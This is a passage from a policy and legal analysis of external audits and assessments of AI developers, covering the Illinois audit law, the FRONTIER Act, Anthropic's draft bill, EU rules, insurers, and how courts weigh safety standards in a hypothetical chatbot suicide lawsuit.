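The audit covers the whole section of the law that requires the framework, so the auditor also checks the reports that developers must publish with new models and the regular summaries of internal risks that they must send to the state's emergency management agency. An auditor could find that a developer followed its framework but still broke the law by leaving its test results out of a published report.

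#### Independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first.

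The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet written an accepted equivalent for frontier AI frameworks. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has a point, although Illinois has given standard writers until 2028 to develop the standards.

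The developer must give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the law. It may require them to read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for model weights, but a ban on notes would make it hard for an auditor to keep the evidence behind a disputed finding. The auditor should settle in the contract how it can keep evidence, and describe any serious restriction in its report.

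#### The certified conclusion

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how the developer could improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

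The text doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer promises to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons. It releases four models in a year and tests three on time, but tests the fourth two weeks after release. One auditor might call this substantial compliance with a single deviation, while another might conclude that the developer broke its most important promise. Auditors should decide before they start which commitments are important enough that a single breach rules out a clean conclusion.

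#### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

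The developer therefore makes the first decision about what the public can see. Under the engrossed text, even officials who request the report are entitled only to a redacted version. This is a weakness, because an official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure needs to read the removed passage.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty is trivial for the largest developers, so the law will depend heavily on publicity.

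Illinois may eventually accept a federal audit instead. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements, and a developer that complies with it would then count as complying with the Illinois law.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

Auditing a company against a framework it wrote itself can reward vague promises. Suppose developer A promises to have outside biologists test every model and to delay release if novices do twice as well with the model's help. Developer B promises only to "consider appropriate testing". If A misses one test, it has broken its framework and could pay a penalty, whereas B's promise is so vague that it would be hard to break.

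Supporters of this approach can reply that it still constrains companies. Each company has to address all ten topics and publish its framework, so journalists, customers and rivals can compare A's with B's. If B materially weakens its framework, it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Companies also can't make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

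These rules make it difficult for a developer to ignore a topic or quietly abandon a promise. They do much less to prevent weak promises, because the law requires the framework to describe an approach to each topic but sets no minimum standard for it. Publication hasn't solved this problem so far either, since the vague commitments that the NYU Stern Center criticised were in published frameworks.

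Auditors can make their published reports more useful by listing every commitment that was too vague to test, which gives readers a reason to ask about them. For example, a report could list 31 commitments that the developer kept, two that it broke and nine that it worded too loosely for any auditor to check.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require both kinds of assessment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and its money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

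| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but it must report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Annual compliance audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

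The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, but would improve on it by letting auditors question staff and examine systems as well as read materials. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were specific, developer B's promise to "consider appropriate testing" would no longer be enough. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that refused an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million.

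Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out a gap in the tiers. A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid an IVO because it had little revenue. The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing. Both would be easy to fix in the bill's text.

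#### How an IVO would work

A very large developer would choose its own IVO from those the Under Secretary had licensed. The assessment would then follow a fixed timetable:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer therefore can't hold back a bad report.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will carry out any corrections the report recommends.
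3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

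If an IVO finds inadequate safeguards but no imminent catastrophe, the July text gives the government no clear power to make the developer fix them. A developer could answer every report on time, publish the criticism and leave its safeguards unchanged. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to have more ways to push companies to fix such problems early.

#### Can an assessor apply "acceptable levels"?

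An IVO would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Taken literally, this could let very dangerous models pass. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure American regulators use when weighing safety rules. The model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10,000 × $13 million, or $13 billion. That is less than the benefits, so the model passes, though hardly anyone would call the risk acceptable.

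The result also depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. If the accident would kill a million people, the model passes when the chance of the accident is 0.1% (an expected loss of $13 billion) and fails when it is 1% ($130 billion). Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of a loss of control. They could also disagree about the benefits, especially if the developer supplied the forecast. Because the definition requires only that total benefits exceed the risk, a model could pass even if a cheap safeguard would make it much safer.

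The bill's supporters reasonably reply that IVOs wouldn't have to make this calculation from scratch. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary can approve the application only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Expert panels can advise on particular risks. An approved plan might, for example, require that a team of biologists fail to get a complete weapons protocol from the model after 200 hours of trying, which an assessor can check. Fathom argues that one public standard with competing methods will keep up with the technology better than tests written into a statute.

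The official who approves the plan would then make the difficult judgement, and a public official is the right person to do so. But IVOs could have different plans, and developers would choose which IVO to use. King expects competition to reward good work because no developer wants an assessor that is slow, incompetent or expensive, but a thorough assessor may well be slow and expensive. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not acted on its advice. This is a strong incentive, but for catastrophic risks the evidence may come too late. It would be safer for the Under Secretary to set one minimum threshold for each major risk and let IVOs compete on how to test for it.

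#### From the June draft to December

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. That draft included IVOs and would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the block, according to King. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and gave the FRONTIER Act a narrower rule, which would block only new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks.

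*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revised version that would let stronger state laws stay in force, but she hadn't released the full text by November 29, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the revision would also expand independent verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That would address the biggest weakness of the July text.

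When the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and may want stronger safeguards. Even so, two of the three speakers on Keith's panel doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Developers should therefore plan for the Illinois audit and treat the federal one as a possibility.

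### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. Politico reported on it on October 16, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

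The two bills differ most in how much power they give the government:

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can assess the largest developers? | IVOs that the government has licensed | Evaluators that have registered |
| Who sets detailed rules? | The Under Secretary, with broad powers | The government has very little power to make rules |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the department's request |

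Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, in comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Bullock argues that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Something very similar happened with pollution audits in Gujarat. He also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better access to information and auditors who work with a developer continuously.

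Anthropic has reason to want limits on the US government's power to stop models. In June, the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and Bullock acknowledges that a president could abuse emergency powers against a company he disliked. That is a reason to involve a judge in shutdowns, but it doesn't explain why the draft omits licences for evaluators.

The draft would also override some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the company would revise this part and clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators. Cimino described the text, which places no duty on anyone, as language for discussion shared with a small number of congressional offices.

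### The White House accord

The voluntary White House accord sets the earliest deadline. Its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have until December 31, 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

Because the accord doesn't say what an auditor must test or see, a company could arguably keep its promise by hiring either an accounting firm to review its paperwork or a research group to attack its models. These would produce very different evidence, so readers will learn little from an announcement that a company has "hired an external auditor" until the company publishes the scope of the work.

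The companies could use the first round to prepare for the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. An auditor hired this month could check a company's framework against SB 315's ten topics and identify the promises that nobody can test. The company would then have most of 2027 to rewrite them.

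### When the European Union requires an outside body

The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. For example, the Act classes software for sorting job applications as high-risk, but a company that sells it doesn't need an outside assessor. The company must check its own system against the Act's requirements, prepare the documentation and sign a declaration.

Outside assessment applies mainly to two groups. One is providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition. They can assess themselves only if they fully apply European standards, or official specifications, that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor that a national government has designated. Because most of the standards are late, more of these providers may need a notified body than legislators expected. Their obligations start in December 2027.

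The other group makes AI for products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. If the existing law requires a notified body to assess the product, that body also checks the AI requirements. These obligations start in August 2028. Makers of ordinary consumer chatbots belong to neither group.

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators. But developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to doing their own tests.

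The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help the market grow. The Commission could ask to see the call and the replies.

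Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the developer's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating. Those experts would work for the Commission, so the developer couldn't replace them with more lenient ones.

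### Buyers

A buyer can demand an assessment before any law requires one. Microsoft, for example, requires some suppliers of AI services to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Large customers have more influence than small ones, and they can ask for whatever evidence suits their use.

Buyers often ask for the wrong evidence, a management-system certificate, because it is easy to request and compare. A school district buying the chatbot needs to know how it replies to suicidal teenagers. Its contract could require a pass on the suicide-safety clause for the version students will use, a copy of the full report, notice before the company changes the model or filters, and the right to end the contract without penalty if the company lets the result lapse. One district might lack the bargaining power to get all this, but twenty districts using the same contract could probably get it and share the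 cost of having a clinician read the report.

### Insurers

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms.

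If the chatbot company's insurer adopted the broad exclusion, the company might have to pay for its own defence and any damages after a user's death. It would then have a reason to buy specialist cover, and the specialist insurer could require an assessment first. William Merrill's laboratory found its first customers this way. But an exclusion creates demand for assessments only if the company fears a large loss and someone is willing to sell it cover. Otherwise the company may go uninsured.

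The AI Underwriting Company is trying to combine assessment with insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data or behaves harmfully. A certificate lasts a year, and new technical tests are run at least every quarter. In early 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its agents based on this certification.

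Quarterly testing is an advantage over a yearly audit for products that change so often. There isn't yet enough public claims data to judge whether the insurer's interest in avoiding claims outweighs its interest in selling policies.

AIUC-1 mostly serves businesses that buy AI agents from other businesses. A certificate could reassure a bank that a customer-service agent won't easily leak account details. Parents would still need to see how many long conversations with suicidal users the chatbot's testers had included, if any.

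### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose job candidates or employees for promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

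The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool that appears to treat women much worse than men.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, for instance when the employer gives its score more weight than anything else. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide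 the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt, careless or hiding a bad result.

The state comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city wasn't enforcing the law effectively either. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, staff sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

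The small number of complaints isn't surprising, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that the employer skipped an audit. People harmed by a frontier model would probably also struggle to find out whether its developer had kept a promise about internal testing.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its law covers developers according to their computing power and revenue, which are easier to check than how much weight a recruiter gives a score. From January 2027, large frontier developers must also register with the state, which will publish a list of them, so anyone can see in 2028 whether a listed company has published its audit. But a published report can still be poor, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat an auditor's work. New York's experience suggests that Illinois should recheck a few audits itself each year.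 The comptroller's staff found most of the potential violations by looking again at companies the city had already reviewed.

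## How courts use standards and assessments to judge care

A company that has paid for an assessment will want the jury to know about it if someone sues. Unless a statute fixes the assessment's weight, the judge decides whether the jury may hear about it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. The injured person must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not.

### The T.J. Hooper

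In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Forecasters had broadcast a storm warning by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs on the same route heard the forecast and took shelter. When the barge and cargo owners sought compensation, the tugs' owner could reply that tug companies didn't generally supply radios.

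Judge Learned Hand ruled against the tugs' owner in 1932. A reliable radio receiver cost little, and a crew that had one would have known to take shelter. Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but said an entire industry can be too slow to adopt useful new equipment. If custom settled the question, companies could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard.

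The decision is a little less bold than its reputation suggests, because some tugs did carry radios and the owner couldn't point to a settled practice of doing without them. A defendant who had followed a firm, long-standing custom would have a better argument.

The same rule appears in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of judge-made law. Under section 295A, courts consider custom when deciding whether someone was negligent, but it isn't decisive if a reasonable person would have acted differently. Under section 288C, a company can likewise comply with every statute and regulation and still be negligent if a reasonable company would have taken further precautions.

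*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) points out that custom deserves weight mainly because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience. AI companies have had little time to learn. Even if none of them tested a chatbot on conversations longer than ten messages, a jury could find that a reasonable company would have done so.

Courts treat doctors differently, usually judging them by the accepted practice of their profession. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that this "customary care" rule may suit AI better, because practices are changing quickly and a jury would struggle to derive a single standard from them. Under this rule, a developer that followed a recognised school of thought would meet the standard of care, even if other experts strongly disagreed. It would still be liable for obviously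 unacceptable practices, and experts would have to explain the customs in court.

Such a rule would make written standards much more powerful, since they would be some of the best evidence of custom. But a handful of companies set the customs in frontier AI, and the rule would let them decide how careful they have to be. AI engineers also have no licensing body that can discipline them, and Hurwitz and Lu think this may make courts less willing to defer to them. That is a good reason not to defer, because deference makes more sense when a profession can expel its careless members.

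### Negligence per se

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a law can establish that someone breached their duty of care if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the injured person from the kind of harm that occurred. In the classic example, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court treated driving after dark without the lights required by law as negligence in itself.

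The violation must also be logically connected to the careless act. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had no medical licence, and the same court held that the missing licence didn't show that the treatment was careless. Similarly, if the chatbot company's auditor had failed to register in California, that wouldn't be evidence of how the chatbot answers suicidal users.

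Violating a private standard isn't normally negligence per se, because no legislature enacted the standard. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an industry electrical code and the power company's internal standards only as evidence of negligence, but the company's failure to comply with a federal permit condition counted towards negligence per se.

Vague laws rarely have this effect either. If a law required chatbots to "respond safely", the jury would have to decide what that means. A requirement to include a crisis line in the first reply would be easy to apply. A company that violated it could still argue that it had a good excuse, which courts sometimes accept when compliance would have increased the danger.

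Some families have already tried this approach against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits that allege a violation of California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If the argument succeeds, these families won't need a technical standard to prove breach. But deliberateness is hard to prove, and OpenAI will probably argue that it never intended the replies.

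### A survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for decisions in which terms such as "industry standard" appeared near "liability", or the names of standards bodies appeared alongside terms such as "safer alternative design". They reviewed the results by hand and kept 107 cases in which the court discussed a standard's relevance substantially.

They also disclose an unusual amount of help from AI. After preparing case summaries and a detailed outline, they gave them to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for more patterns and wrote the first draft of the survey and of the part on AI liability. They then revised the draft, and in one prompt they asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up. Even so, a footnote in the published article combines two unrelated cases into one, so a lawyer should read any decision before citing it from the article. The broad findings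 are more dependable because they agree with the Restatement and well-known older cases.

Courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and they rarely treat non-compliance as enough by itself to prove a breach. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), for example, the jury could consider ISO standards when deciding whether a company had been careful, but the judge would not tell it that violating one was automatically a breach. Ignoring a safety standard may still be strong evidence of negligence, though a company can sometimes rebut it with a good explanation.

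A standard may do little to help a defendant, as a trial over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot shows. The judge let Tesla rely on SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, to argue that drivers had to supervise the system. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025. Because J3016 doesn't require any safeguards, relying on it was weaker evidence of care than passing a safety test would have been.

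#### Questions about a standard

The survey is most useful for the questions it draws from the cases. Five of them would matter for the chatbot.

| Question | How a court handled it | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| What is it supposed to prove? | *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023) allowed testimony that a company had promoted its compliance with standards without testing for it | The family could use the suicide-safety clause to show that the company's advertising was misleading |
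| Who wrote it? | *Bhoodai* treated ISO's development process as a reason to trust its standards | A clause written by outside clinicians should count for more than one written by chatbot companies |
| Whom does it address? | *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005) rejected the use of workplace safety rules against a manufacturer, because the rules bind employers | A standard for companies that train models may not fit one that licenses a model |
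| When did it appear? | *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) held that a 1975 standard couldn't by itself prove what was widely known in 1974 | A standard from 2028 would be poor evidence of what companies knew in 2027 |
| Did the expert apply it properly? | *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001) excluded an expert who listed standards but never applied them | The assessor must connect the clause to the conversations in dispute |

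Whether a party can use a later standard as evidence depends on what the party wants to prove. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), the injured side could use one to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI companies can expect to face this argument often because their products and standards change quickly.

A judge's ruling on expert evidence can decide a case before the jury hears anything. In federal court, the judge must find that an expert's method is reliable, and can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead. That could include an official-looking standard, which jurors might easily mistake for the law. An assessor who expects to testify should therefore record why each test was a suitable measure of the risk, since showing that the tests followed a standard may not satisfy the judge.

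Management-system certificates will be particularly hard to use. Hurwitz and Lu expect lawyers to fight over documents and audit trails to establish whether a company really followed a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. Even if it did, a family could reply that the company's process never addressed how danger builds up in long conversations.

A company's own policies can also become evidence. Departing from an internal safety policy can help prove negligence if the departure increased the risk. A promise doesn't automatically create a new legal duty, though. Courts usually look for evidence that someone relied on the promise or that it made the danger worse. The chatbot company should still avoid promising that a clinician will review every complaint within five days if it can't deliver that.

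#### What the survey can't show

The 107 cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often a company that met a standard wins. Most lawsuits settle without a written decision. If a good assessment leads a family not to sue, or leads both sides to settle for a small sum, a search of judges' opinions won't find the case. The survey could therefore miss the cases in which compliance helped most.

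"Almost never conclusive" also describes a legal rule, not how often companies that comply with a standard win. Jurors can find compliance convincing even after a judge tells them it isn't conclusive. To measure its effect, researchers would need a sample of claims that included settlements and unreported verdicts, and a way to compare companies that met a standard with similar ones that didn't.

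Most of the cases concern physical products and equipment, such as ladders, forklifts and power lines, which usually have older and better-tested standards than AI does. Judges may therefore give AI standards less weight, or they may give them more because jurors know so little about how to build a chatbot. Hurwitz and Lu sensibly leave this open and present their work as a set of recurring questions.

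### When the claim is about a defective product

Many suits over chatbots claim both negligence and product liability. For product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, whether in how the company made a particular item, in the design, or in the warnings. The test for a design defect depends on the state. The person may have to show that the product was less safe than users would expect, that its risks outweighed its benefits, or that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

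Strict product liability doesn't depend on whether the company was careful, so some courts won't let the jury hear that a product met a standard. The leading example is *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), in which a carpenter fell through a mobile scaffold. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that evidence of compliance with government regulations or industry standards is inadmissible to show that a design isn't defective under the test that weighs its risks against its benefits. The court reasoned that such evidence proves nothing about the product's characteristics and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion.

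Other courts admit evidence of compliance. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed evidence that a bicycle helmet met a federal regulation. In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), the Illinois Supreme Court let juries consider compliance without treating it as a complete defence. California takes a middle position. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), its Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would cost, but not to show that the manufacturer had been careful.

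California's approach seems better than Pennsylvania's, provided the judge explains the limits clearly. The Pennsylvania rule is logical if the question is only about the product. But weighing risks against benefits involves judgements that engineers make when they write standards, and excluding those standards leaves jurors to rely more on each side's paid experts.

The chatbot company's assessment could be central evidence in one state and inadmissible in another. A jury deciding both negligence and design defect claims might hear about the assessment but be told to consider it only on negligence. An assessment that records measurements of the chatbot itself should be easier to use than a certificate for the company's management, because the measurements describe the product.

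#### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is one. In its filings in the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a federal court in Florida in October 2026 that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

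In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, even though the court had decided that their platforms weren't products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that this decision kept the product liability claims from reaching the jury. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, Meta expects to win on appeal. If courts treat chatbots the same way, families will depend on negligence claims, and standards will matter more because juries in negligence cases can usually hear evidence about them.

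### The chatbot case from both sides

Suppose the chatbot company releases version 4.3 in June 2027, with a longer memory of past conversations, and doesn't have it tested. In August a user dies after talking to it for three weeks, and the family sues for negligence.

The company's best evidence is the assessment of version 4.2 in March. The assessor can testify that the chatbot met the suicide-safety clause. The company can add that no law required it to hire an assessor and that few competitors did. It can also argue that the update changed the memory but not the safety filters.

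If the company kept a copy of version 4.3, it can run the test now. A pass would support an argument that skipping the test in June made no difference. It wouldn't show that the company was careful in June, when it didn't know what the result would be.

The family's lawyer would start with the conditions in the assessor's report. The findings on the chatbot's behaviour lapsed on the day of the update, and the suicide-safety clause required a new test after any change to the model. The company therefore had no valid pass when the user died, and it had broken the standard it cited in its defence. The change also mattered because a chatbot with a longer memory may respond differently as danger builds over several conversations.

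A statistician could then remind the jury that 500 clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The company also learned from the report that staff had failed to grade three of 40 complaints. If managers ignored that finding, the family could use the report to show that the managers knew of a weakness.

The omitted safeguard would probably hurt the company most. Suppose its safety staff proposed in April that the chatbot connect users to a trained counsellor when signs of danger built up over several days. A competitor already did this, but managers rejected the idea because of the cost. The company could correctly argue that the clause didn't require the safeguard, but the tugs' owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost with a similar argument about radios.

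On these facts, the family has the much stronger case on whether the company was careless. The family would still have to prove that a new test or a counsellor would probably have prevented the death, which could be much harder. The company might show that the user had refused several offers of help from friends and doctors. The family might answer with conversations in which the user asked the chatbot to find them someone to talk to.

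If the company introduces the counsellor system after the death, the family may not be able to use that change to prove negligence. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. They can admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that the safeguard was feasible if the company disputes this. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability.

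Even if the company loses, the assessment could help it avoid punitive damages. These go beyond compensation, and juries can sometimes award them against a company that consciously disregarded people's safety. Hurwitz and Lu cite several cases in which compliance with industry standards helped defeat a claim for punitive damages. Hiring an assessor and acting on most of the recommendations is decent evidence that the company took safety seriously. The rejected proposal in April would weaken that evidence, especially if an email showed that managers understood the danger.

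### The Hand formula

Judge Hand suggested a way to decide whether a missing precaution is careless in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man responsible for it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared three quantities:

- B, the burden of taking the precaution
- P, the probability of an accident without it
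- L, the loss if the accident happens

Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

Suppose the counsellor system would cost the chatbot company $2 million a year. Without it, there is a 50% chance each year that the chatbot contributes to a death, and the loss from a death is $10 million. The expected harm is therefore $5 million a year (0.5 × $10 million). If the system would prevent all of that harm, the company was careless to reject it, even if no standard required it.

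The answer can change if one of the estimates is wrong.

| Assumption | Expected harm prevented each year | Is leaving out the $2 million system negligent? |
|---|---|---|
| The system prevents every such death | $5 million | Yes |
| It prevents half of them | $2.5 million | Yes |
| It prevents 30% of them | $1.5 million | No |
| It prevents all of them, but the yearly chance of a death is 10% | $1 million | No |

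The second and third rows matter because a fair comparison counts only the harm that the precaution would prevent. The counsellor system is worth its cost if it prevents at least 40% of the expected harm. A company can rarely estimate that share well for a new safeguard, and a test of a few hundred conversations can't measure a small probability precisely. The two sides' experts could easily choose figures that lead to opposite conclusions.

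Some harms and benefits are also difficult to value in money. The system might make users hide their feelings because they don't want a stranger to read their messages, which could put some of them in more danger. It might also help people who were badly distressed but would never have died. And many people would object to any calculation that lets a company leave a user in danger because a safeguard costs slightly too much.

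Courts mostly use the formula as a way of thinking. A judge usually asks jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them an equation. The formula doesn't help the family prove causation, because a precaution can be worthwhile overall and still have made no difference to a particular user.

Standards and assessments are useful here mainly as evidence for the estimates. A published standard that requires a counsellor system would suggest that other companies can afford one. An incident log would help estimate how often things go wrong, and a before-and-after test might show how much the safeguard helps. The company would benefit from a record from April showing that managers looked at this evidence and had a sensible reason for their decision.

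### Three lawsuits over AI safeguards

The American courts hearing these three cases have not yet decided what safeguards a reasonable AI developer must have, but the cases show which omissions are likely to lead to litigation.

#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 a mother sued Character Technologies and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging that Character Technologies' chatbots were responsible for her son's suicide. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, describes the suit as the first to allege bodily injury from interaction with an AI chatbot.

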